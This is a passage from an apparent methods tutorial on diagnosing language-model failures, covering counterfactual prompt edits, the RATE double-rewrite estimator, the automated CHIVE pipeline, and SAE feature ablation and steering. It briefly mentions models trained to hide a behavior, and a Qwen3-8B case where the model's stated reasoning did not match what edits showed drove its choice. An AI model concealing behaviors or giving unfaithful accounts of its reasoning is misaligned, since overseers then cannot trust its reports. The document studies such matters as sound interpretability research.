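Matton and colleagues measured each effect as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with any change in the distribution of answers, whether the answers get better or worse. A failure investigation should use the difference in failure rates instead. The study's method for working with few responses is easier to reuse. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. This lets the results for one question improve the estimates for others.

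### Templates, hand edits and edits by a language model

A template inserts a fixed string into every prompt, so the researcher knows exactly how the versions differ. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used templates to add hints to questions. In one template, the user recalls learning the answer at school. In another, the user's boss will fire them unless they can explain why a given answer is right, and they need the money for their family.

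An edit can change several properties at once, even when the exact difference between the prompts is known. Deleting the second hint, for example, removes the suggested answer, the emotional pressure and the request for an explanation. Testing the suggested answer alone would need a comparison prompt that leaves out only that answer. Templates also work only for properties with a fixed place in the text, such as names, and not for properties like "legal reasoning".

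People can make edits that no template can, and they notice when a sentence stops making sense. But they are slow, and an editor who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally make one version of a prompt harder. Hand edits are most useful for a pilot, or as a standard for judging a language model's edits.

Language models can edit prompts cheaply, but the quality of the edits varies a lot. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's edits by hand in each of two datasets, looking at whether the text was coherent, whether every mention of the concept had changed, and whether anything else had. They found errors in 6% of the edits to questions about social bias and 10% of the edits to medical exam questions. One edit deleted a patient's gender but left "he" further down. Another was meant to delete the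 vital signs but also deleted the body mass index. A third was meant to swap two people's races but also swapped their genders.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports much worse results. Six models each had to change 150 clinical questions just enough to alter the answer, and only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In more than half of the failed attempts, the answer stayed the same. Another 175 attempts altered the answer but changed more of the case than necessary, making up 43% of the 403 attempts that were either valid or too broad. This task is harder than carrying out a specified edit, because the model has to find the right change as well as write it. The success rate also depended heavily on which model did the editing. MedGemma, Google's medical model, produced valid edits 62% to 68% of the time, depending on question difficulty.

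An error rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, so each project needs its own check. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If it contains three errors, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%.

### Correcting for off-target changes by rewriting twice

Reading the edits is a good way to confirm that the property changed, but Reber and colleagues found it less effective for catching off-target changes, such as small improvements in grammar or tone. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), is meant to cancel these changes without identifying them. The editor rewrites each text to change the property, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

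For failures, write $F(x)$ for the failure rate on prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{Re}(x,w)$ for a rewrite of $x$ that sets the property to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For the $n_1$ prompts that originally have the property,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[F\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x_i,0),1)\big)-F\big(\mathrm{Re}(x_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

For the $n_0$ prompts that originally lack the property, the ATU estimate is the average of $F(\mathrm{Re}(x_i,1)) - F(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x_i,1),0))$. The ATE estimate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$.

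Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on puzzles with Arabic names. A language model rewrites the puzzles with English names, and the failure rate falls to 22%. It then rewrites those versions to put the Arabic names back, and the failure rate rises to 34%.

| Version | Arabic names | Rewrites | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 0 | 40% |
| Names removed | No | 1 | 22% |
| Names restored | Yes | 2 | 34% |

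Comparing the first two rows gives an effect of 18 percentage points. RATE compares the last two and gives 12. The original and restored puzzles both have Arabic names, so the 6-point gap between them must come from something else, such as the editor clearing up confusing sentences, or sampling noise if there are few puzzles. The gap measures the effect of the rewriting itself, so it is worth reporting whichever estimate the researcher prefers.

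The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions. For example, GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, whatever else it changes, so both rewrites come out free of them and the comparison is fair. The assumption fails if the changes accumulate with each rewrite. If GPT-4o shortens the text every time, the restored version will tend to be shorter, because it has been rewritten twice and the other version only once.

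Rewriting twice also fails to remove changes that come with the property. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), who train reward models on edited answers in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give the example of length changing along with clarity. An editor who makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, then shorten it again when making it less clear. Because the change in length reverses with the change in clarity, its effect stays in the estimate. Separating the two effects requires edits that vary clarity and length independently.

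The second assumption is additivity. Let $Z$ stand for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it might alter by accident. The outcome has to split into two parts:

$$F = g(W,Z) + h(\xi)$$

so that a typo, for instance, does the same harm whether or not the property is present. The restored version then has an expected failure rate of $g(1,Z)+\mathbb{E}[h(\xi)]$, and the version without the property has $g(0,Z)+\mathbb{E}[h(\xi)]$. By the first assumption the two expectations are equal, so subtracting leaves $g(1,Z)-g(0,Z)$, which is the effect of the property. Reber and colleagues present this proof modestly, as showing only that there are some conditions under which double rewriting works.

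They also tested the method in cases where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but starting with a vowel should have almost no effect. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute the 2-point difference to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, as did a simple comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

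The typo experiment suits RATE almost perfectly, since GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. A second experiment, less tailored to RATE, measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier. This effect should again be about zero, but the researchers made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison followed this correlation. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate, unlike RATE's, drifted downwards as the correlation grew. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive and constant, and RATE's estimate was again the steadiest. On real reward models, single and double rewriting often gave clearly different estimates, but the true effects there are unknown.

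### Why failure rates are harder

Additivity is more doubtful for failure rates than for reward scores, because a reward score can usually rise or fall further, while a failure rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. If rewriting alone removes most of the failures, few remain for the property to cause.

Suppose the original puzzles fail 40% of the time, as before, but the rewrites with English names fail only 4% of the time and the restored ones 8%. RATE gives an effect of 4 points. We could also reasonably assume that Arabic names multiply the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by the same factor in every version. Going from 4% to 8% multiplies the odds by about 2.1. Dividing the original puzzles' odds by 2.1 gives a failure rate of about 24% without Arabic names, so the effect on the original puzzles would be 16 points. The data fit this assumption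 and RATE's equally well.

In the first example, the same calculation gives 13 points instead of 12, so the choice hardly matters. Both calculations treat all puzzles as equally hard, which is good enough for a rough check. The two assumptions give similar answers when the gap between the original and restored versions is small. If the gap is large, RATE measures the effect of the property in tidied-up prompts, and applying that result to the prompts users write is a guess. It is then better to write an edit that changes less.

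### Measuring the feature before and after

The prompt edit tests the property in the feature's label, and labels are often wrong. So the researcher should also run the SAE on both versions of the prompt and record the feature's activation. If the feature labeled "Foreign languages, names" is just as active on Peter and John as on Omar and Mahmoud, a fall in failures would still be evidence about Arabic names, but little evidence about that feature.

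An edit can leave the feature active even when the label is right. One of the medical questions in Matton and colleagues' study describes a patient with anorexia who insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals. Deleting the statement that she is anorexic had little effect on any of the models' answers. The researchers suspect that the models could infer the condition from the rest of the description. If so, a feature for eating disorders would probably stay active after the edit, and measuring its activation would reveal the problem. The researchers expect this problem to be smaller when information is replaced instead of deleted, because the edited text gives the model a new value to use.

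The measurement should include the feature's maximum activation over the prompt as well as its average, because lengthening the prompt can by itself lower the average. Checking closely related features also helps, since a more specialized one may now activate instead. The irrelevant edit should be checked in the same way, because it is a poor control if it also changes the feature's activation.

If some edits don't change the feature's activation, the researcher can report results separately for the prompts where it did change. Choosing prompts this way is safer than choosing them by whether the model failed, but the estimate then applies only to those prompts. If activation and failures both fall, the result is consistent with the mediation claim but doesn't establish it, because the edit also changed everything else the model computes from the names.

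### CHIVE, an automated version

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the whole procedure. Their four-step pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts from a surprising behavior and looks for the part of the prompt that causes it.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
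2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. For each, it writes a yes/no question that decides whether a response shows the behavior. That question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and draws 30 new responses, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every one.
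4. **Verify.** A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and checks that each edit did what its description says. Investigations need at least 8 to enter the evaluation data.

In the paper's main example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explains an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max` − 1 and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually claimed that it returns a number from 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the parameter names caused the error, so it renamed them `a` and `b`, and the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. In other experiments, the agent tried different names and tested rival explanations.

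| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| `a` and `b` | 3% |
| `a` and `min` | 17% |
| `max` and `offset` | 7% |
| `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
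| Added request to find bugs | 43% |

This is strong evidence that the names affect the error rate. The more strongly the names suggest the ends of a range, the higher the error rate, and `upper` and `lower` cause many errors even though they aren't the original words. Changing either name alone removes most of the errors. The surrounding script seems to have no effect.

Other parts of the agent's report are weaker. It lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so there may be a second cause, or closer reading may help somewhat. The effect of the comment is unclear because a fall from 87% to 73%, with 30 responses in each condition, has a 95% interval of about −7 to 33 points.

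The fixed question also has a gap: it counts a response that never states the function's range as free of the error, so an edit that made Gemma skip the range would appear to fix the error. Nearly all the experiments use one script, so they don't show how often parameter names mislead Gemma in other code. The pipeline's creators expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, and they use only the measured results of the edits as ground truth.

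Editing a prompt can also provide evidence against a model's explanation of what it did. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

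### Thresholds, filters and cost

Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a certain edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest.

The wide gap between the thresholds protects the labels from noise. For a behavior that occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points. An edit with no effect will therefore show a change of more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never one of 50. However, the gap also excludes moderate effects, including the 44-point effect of asking Gemma to find bugs. Even an edit that completely eliminates a behavior can't reach 50 points if the behavior only occurred 30% of the time. Investigating failures where 10-point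 effects matter would require many more prompts and different thresholds.

Three filters, all using language models, then remove claims that would make poor test items. The first scores how concrete the supposed mechanism is. It is meant to exclude unstable behavior, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The second gives an agent a description of the edit and has it rerun the experiment using its own wording. In the third, a model that doesn't know the result compares the two prompts and flags edits that changed more than one thing.

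The second and third filters each keep about 90% of the claims that reach them, and the first is much stricter. For Gemma, the three filters and the balancing of true and false claims together reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The second filter is worth using in any study of prompt edits, because an effect that disappears when someone else makes the same edit in different words was probably caused by the wording.

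A full investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Roughly half goes to the experiments and most of the rest to verification. A lighter version with 10 responses per prompt and fewer experiments costs about $0.90. The researchers found that an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus.

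### Whether SAE readings help predict the result of an edit

If feature labels show why a model behaves as it does, they should help someone predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with their collection of claims. An agent, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had only the transcript in one condition, and in another it could also query an SAE up to five times. Each query covered up to 32 tokens and returned the labels of the 15 most active features for each token.

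The score was the AUROC, the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the Gemma claims, Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and 0.812 with the SAE. GPT-5.5 went from 0.819 to 0.809, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.746. Varying the number of queries and tokens made no real difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. The SAE didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B either, and two other tools for reading activations did no better.

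The SAE's readings reversed the agent's verdict on 13% of the claims where the edit changed the behavior and 8% of those where it didn't. Most reversals were to "no effect", which is correct only when the edit didn't change the behavior, so the corrected verdicts and new errors roughly canceled out.

The researchers' main explanation is that the readings describe the edited property and the behavior but not the connection between them. Their closest evidence comes from one of the other tools, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, its output explicitly identified the property as the cause in only three. In one case, Gemma called a tool with "xqc", the name of a popular streamer, which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Changing that setting eliminated the behavior. But the autoencoder's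 descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the setting didn't matter. SAE labels are likely to have the same problem to a greater degree, since a label such as "names of streamers" doesn't describe a cause.

Earlier studies did find that such tools help, but in models that researchers had trained to hide a particular behavior. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the hidden behavior then tends to show up in the activations as something foreign to the prompt. The cause of ordinary behavior is already in the prompt, where the agent can read it. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information, in which case finding it would require studying the model's weights or circuits, or whether current tools fail to extract it.

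The agent always received a specific edit to judge, so the experiment didn't test whether features can suggest properties worth testing. The researchers doubt that such suggestions are hard to come up with. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behavior, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But four cases are few, and the researchers accept that scanning large numbers of transcripts is a separate use. Ranking features by failure rate across a whole benchmark is much closer to that use.

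The agent also had read-only access to activations. It could not change them or run the edited prompt, because either would have come close to performing the experiment it was supposed to predict. As a result, nobody knows the best score that reading alone could achieve, since some edits may have effects that no one could foresee. Because the agent could not suppress a feature and observe the effect on behavior, the experiment is not evidence against using SAEs in that way.

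## Removing the feature inside the model

Replacing Omar with Peter changes many features besides the one under test. Ablation keeps the prompt the same and removes one feature's contribution while the model runs. If Arabic names affect the answer through that feature, removing it should eliminate some of the failures the names cause.

### The procedure

1. Run the prompt through the model up to the SAE's layer.
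2. Encode each token's activations $x$ with the SAE, and read off the feature's activation level $f_j$.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, which is $f_j$ times the feature's direction $d_j$ (column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$).
4. Let the remaining layers run on the result.
5. Score the response with the same rule as for the unmodified model.

The third step is the ablation itself:

$$x' = x - f_j\,d_j$$

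If the model writes out its reasoning, the subtraction has to continue on every token it generates, because the feature may activate again on those tokens.

The subtraction does nothing where the feature is inactive, so the researcher should record how many tokens the ablation changed and by how much. Encoding $x'$ again also helps, because the subtraction may not remove all of the feature's activation. With a ReLU encoder whose weights for the feature are $w_j$, the new activation is $f_j(1 - w_j \cdot d_j)$. If $w_j \cdot d_j$ is 0.8, a fifth of the original activation remains.

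As with prompt edits, the results should include both the failures the ablation fixed and the successes it turned into failures, since the two can cancel out.

### Keeping the SAE's error out of the result

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Write $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is the error. A tempting way to ablate a feature is to set it to zero, decode, and put the result in place of the original activations. Compared with the unmodified model, this makes two changes:

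$$(\hat{x} - f_j\,d_j) - x = -f_j\,d_j - \varepsilon$$

The second change can easily be larger. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At one layer, the SAE accounted for 96% of the variance in the activations, but running the model on the reconstruction still raised its prediction loss by 0.58. That amounts to typically cutting the probability of the correct next token by about 44%.

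Suppose a model gives these failure rates:

| Activations at the SAE's layer | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| Reconstruction | 52% |
| Reconstruction without the feature | 47% |

Comparing the first and last rows suggests that removing the feature causes failures. Comparing the last two shows that it prevents some.

One sound solution is to subtract the feature from the original activations, as in the formula for $x'$, which leaves the error in place. The other is to use the reconstruction as the baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the reconstruction baseline to study how removing a feature changes the model's output scores, but keep the error when they measure accuracy on tasks. For failures, keeping the error is usually better, because the baseline is then the model that people use. With a reconstruction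 baseline, some of the failures under study come from the SAE. The drawback of keeping the error is that it may contain information about the property, which the ablation doesn't remove.

### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting the whole contribution sets the feature to zero. More generally, the researcher can set it to any value $r$:

$$x' = x + (r - f_j)\,d_j$$

Setting an SAE feature to zero is a natural way to remove it, since most features are inactive on most tokens. It also avoids having to choose an intervention strength, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses it in a study of image models. Zero is a less natural choice for a feature that is active on nearly every token, because the feature is rarely zero when the model runs normally.

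Another option is to set the feature to its average activation, but the result depends on which tokens are averaged. A rarely active feature averages close to zero over ordinary text, but its average may be high over puzzles about Omar and Mahmoud, in which case the ablation would leave the feature on. Using the average at every token also turns the feature on where it was off.

The third option is to take the value from another prompt, such as the same puzzle with English names. This fits the names claim best, because it changes the feature by as much as the prompt edit does. However, the tokens in the two prompts have to line up, which is difficult if "Mahmoud" takes three tokens and "John" takes one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead draws replacement values at random from the feature's distribution, either at every token or only where the feature is active,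 to check whether zeroing itself distorts the results.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that these methods differ in how much of the signal they remove. Let $a$ be the activation level on the original prompt, $a'$ the level on the edited one, and $r$ the replacement value. The share of the difference that the ablation removes is

$$k = \frac{a - r}{a - a'}$$

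Suppose the feature's level is 8 on "Omar" and 2 on "Peter". Setting it to an overall average of 4 removes 67% of the difference. Setting it to zero removes 133%, a larger change than swapping the names would make. If setting it to zero reduces failures and setting it to the average doesn't, the only reason may be that zero is a larger change. When the feature is inactive on the edited prompt, setting it to zero removes 100% of the difference.

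### Which tokens, layers and features

The safest default is to ablate the feature on every token where it is active. A feature for Arabic names will be active mainly on the names, while the answer comes at the end, so ablating it only at the final token might change nothing. The usual exception is the first token, which in many models is a marker that begins every text. Marks and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma-2-2B that are active mostly on this marker. These features can strongly affect the output but are hard to interpret, so the researchers did not ablate them.

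The effect of the ablation can depend on the layer. If the ablation comes too early, later layers may recompute that the names are Arabic from the remaining information. If it comes too late, the model may already have copied the information from the names to the tokens where it forms the answer. Repeating the ablation at several layers, each with its own SAE, helps locate the effect, but each layer counts as another test.

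A feature can rank highly for its association with the model's output and still have little effect when removed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised this probability to 40.3%, while ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed it, even though doing so altered the activations four times as much.

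They chose this example after seeing the results, but their aggregate results are similar. Across four combinations of model and SAE, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of the ablations that had any effect, which is worse than random guessing. Gradients, which approximate ablation with less compute, got it right in 91–97%. Correlation probably did badly in part because it used only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.

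Sometimes the researcher should remove a group of features together, because one SAE may use several features for what another represents with one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* allows up to eight features to stand in for one. The researcher should choose the group before the test, for instance by taking all features whose labels mention Arabic names.

### Removing gender from a classifier

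Marks and colleagues used ablation to fix a classifier that relied on the wrong information. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender alone was enough to classify every example correctly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

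They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and one on Gemma-2-2B, and found the features that most affected each classifier's decisions, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. They inspected these by hand, without using any test data, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the person's profession. One of the irrelevant features promoted words associated with women. They then set all the irrelevant features to zero.

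| Model and condition | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma, random features removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
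| Gemma, irrelevant features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so the ablation removed nearly all of the dependence. This is good evidence that the 55 removed features together carried gender information to the decision, but much weaker evidence that any particular one of them did.

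The random control is weak because it matched the number of features removed but not their strength, and most features in each of the Pythia SAEs never activated in a small sample of text. A comparison with neurons, the individual units of the model's layers, is more informative. The researchers removed the 43 neurons in Gemma that contributed most to its use of gender, and even used the test labels to find them. Accuracy in the worst group fell to 5.6%, so removing influential parts of a model doesn't automatically help.

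The Gemma results also show that ablation can cause damage that looks like lost information. Accuracy rose only to 76.0% after ablation, but retraining just the final classification step on the same biased data raised it to 95.0%. The information about profession was still there, but the original final step couldn't use it properly without the ablated features. A test of whether those features caused the original failures should use the figures from before retraining, because retraining produces a different classifier.

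### How the effect depends on the layer and the SAE

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations on a much larger scale. They studied features that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants, because there is little doubt about what these features represent. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. They compared the results with those for random features of similar strength. They also checked how often the word kept roughly the same rank among possible words, as read from the activations at the same layer.

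| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Word keeps its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
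| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

The effect was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but it was often tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers a word's odds by about a quarter of one percent. Averages are larger because a minority of features have big effects. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average change grew from −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.26 in the last. Ablations in early layers changed the word's final score less but changed the activations of later layers more. In Llama, however, the largest average change, −1.83, was in the second layer.

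Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are largely redundant, because the word nearly always keeps its rank when they are removed. The evidence is mixed, since Llama also has by far the largest median drop in logit, and a word that scores well above the alternatives can lose much of its score and still keep its rank. They also tested LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, so the difference could come from the models instead.

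Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the logit by 0.38 with a GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. In layer 1, SAEs that allowed 25 active features per token gave an average change of −0.152, compared with −0.036 for SAEs that allowed 100. The size of an ablation's effect therefore depends partly on the SAE, and a result from one SAE may not hold for another trained on the same model.

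### When removing the feature changes nothing

If removing the feature doesn't change the failure rate, the feature may have no role in the failures, but this result doesn't rule one out.

Removing one feature may change nothing because another feature can also produce the failures. For example, removing either of two features alone might leave the failure rate at 50%, while removing both lowers it to 30%. Testing every pair in a group of ten takes 45 experiments, so it is quicker to remove the whole group first. If the failure rate doesn't change, the pairs aren't worth testing. If it falls, the researcher can put features back one at a time.

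Later layers may also offset the change. When researchers ablate one component, others often appear to compensate, an effect called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied it in models judging whether statements were true. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal behind the verdict. Many later components opposed the verdict, and their opposition shrank roughly in proportion when the researchers weakened the signal. They argue that nothing switches on after the ablation, because the opposition already existed and depends on the signal. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. The proportions may differ elsewhere, because the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, and these weren't SAE features.

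Suppose a feature adds 3 to the score of a wrong answer, and a later component responds to it by subtracting 2. Ablating the feature also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. That drop is the overall effect of removing the feature, but it understates the feature's direct effect on the wrong answer's score.

Ablating the feature at the wrong layer or position can also produce a null result. One check is to run an SAE at a later layer after the ablation. If a feature for Arabic names is still active there, the ablation didn't remove the information, and the null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. If no such feature is active, and the confidence interval for the change in failures lies close to zero, the evidence that the original feature doesn't cause the failures is much stronger.

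### When removing the feature reduces failures

The main alternative explanation for a positive result is that the ablation disrupted the model in general. This is especially likely to mislead a researcher who tests only prompts that the model used to fail. On puzzles with two possible answers, an ablation that made the model guess at random would fix half of those failures. It would also turn half of the successes into failures, so a model that originally failed 40% of the puzzles would now fail 50%. The test set therefore has to include prompts that the model got right before the ablation.

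Removing random features of similar strength shows how much damage to expect from removing any such features. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of words, and Gemma-2-2B has to find one of the pairs in a new list and give its label. On examples that the model had answered correctly, removing nine features that were active on nearly all of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When 20 random sets of nine features were removed instead, matched for how often and how strongly they activate, accuracy averaged 93.6%. Across all the tasks and SAEs, removing random sets lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points on average, so a 5-point drop after removing a chosen feature could easily be no larger than the drop from removing random ones.

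Comparison features sometimes need to be matched on direction as well as strength. Cho and colleagues also compared their single-word features with others whose directions were as close as possible to the model's representation of the same word. In Llama's second layer, removing the single-word features lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, and removing the comparison features lowered it by 1.32. Most of the effect in that layer therefore came from disturbing the general direction, which the researchers would have missed if they had matched features only for strength.

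An older example shows why the choice of test prompts matters. In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool for finding neurons by what they respond to and switching them off. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes using it to study why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Transluce reported that removing neurons linked to Bible verses raised accuracy on number comparisons by 21 percentage points. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so the model could plausibly have been treating the numbers as verses. But a model that became more inclined to choose the number with fewer digits would also improve on pairs like this one. Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the longer number is larger, would separate the two explanations. Neurons also usually respond to several unrelated things, so removing them probably affected more than the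 model's handling of Bible verses.

Logic puzzles with English names provide another check on general damage, as long as they activate the feature somewhat. Suppose the ablation lowers the failure rate from 50% to 35% with Arabic names and from 30% to 27% with English ones. The effect of the names falls from 20 points to 8, so about 12 points of it seem to pass through the feature.

Even a clear result may not hold for other kinds of prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts and found that few of them changed the model's output scores in a consistent direction. A feature that causes errors in logic puzzles could be harmless or useful in translation, so anyone who plans to switch it off permanently has to measure failures there too.

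## Strengthening the feature inside the model

Ablation can only test a feature on prompts where the feature is active. Steering adds the feature where it is weak or absent, such as in logic puzzles about Peter and John. If the feature for Arabic names can cause wrong answers, strengthening it in those puzzles should produce some.

### The procedure

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at the SAE's layer:

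$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_j$$

The strength $\alpha$ is on the same scale as the feature's activation, so setting $\alpha = 6$ imitates raising the activation by 6. The rest of the procedure is the same as for ablation, and the SAE's reconstruction error again does not affect the comparison.

Another option is to set the feature to the same high level everywhere. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoids this because it would strengthen the feature on some prompts but weaken it on others where it was already above that level.

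The choice of tokens also changes which claim the experiment tests. Adding the direction on the names imitates what happens when the model reads an Arabic name. Adding it on every token the model writes tests whether the feature interferes with writing the answer.

### Choosing the strength

The most useful increases keep the feature within the range it reaches naturally. Suppose its level is 8 on "Omar" and 2 on "Peter", and rarely passes 12 in any text. Adding 6 on the English names raises the feature to the level that Arabic names produce, and adding 10 raises it to the top of its usual range. Larger increases give the later layers activations unlike any they normally process, so the resulting failures are weak evidence about the model's ordinary behavior.

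Studies differ in how much they strengthen a feature. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) adds each feature's average activation on successful responses. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a multiple of the activation of the most active feature in the prompt, which can push a normally weak feature far beyond its own range.

Duan uses a strength of 1 for every feature, but this doesn't always change the activations by the same amount. In one of the SAEs, for Llama-3.1-8B, the directions differ in length, and longer directions tended to produce larger interventions. It is therefore better to compare features, including the random features used as controls, at strengths that move the activations the same distance, where the distance is $\alpha$ times the length of $d_j$.

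### Plotting failures against strength

A single strength can mislead, so the researcher should run the same puzzles at several. For the names feature, the results might look like this, with broken text counted as failure:

| Amount added | Feature's level on the names | Failure rate | Failure rate with random features | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 34% | 30% | 0% |
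| 6 | 8 | 38% | 31% | 0% |
| 10 | 12 | 43% | 33% | 2% |
| 20 | 22 | 71% | 68% | 35% |

Adding 6 to the feature's activation raises failures by 8 points, 7 points more than random features do. If real Arabic names raise failures by 20 points, the feature at its natural level reproduces less than half of their effect. The increase in the last row is much larger, but it is weak evidence that the feature causes failures, because random features cause nearly the same increase and about half of the failures are broken text.

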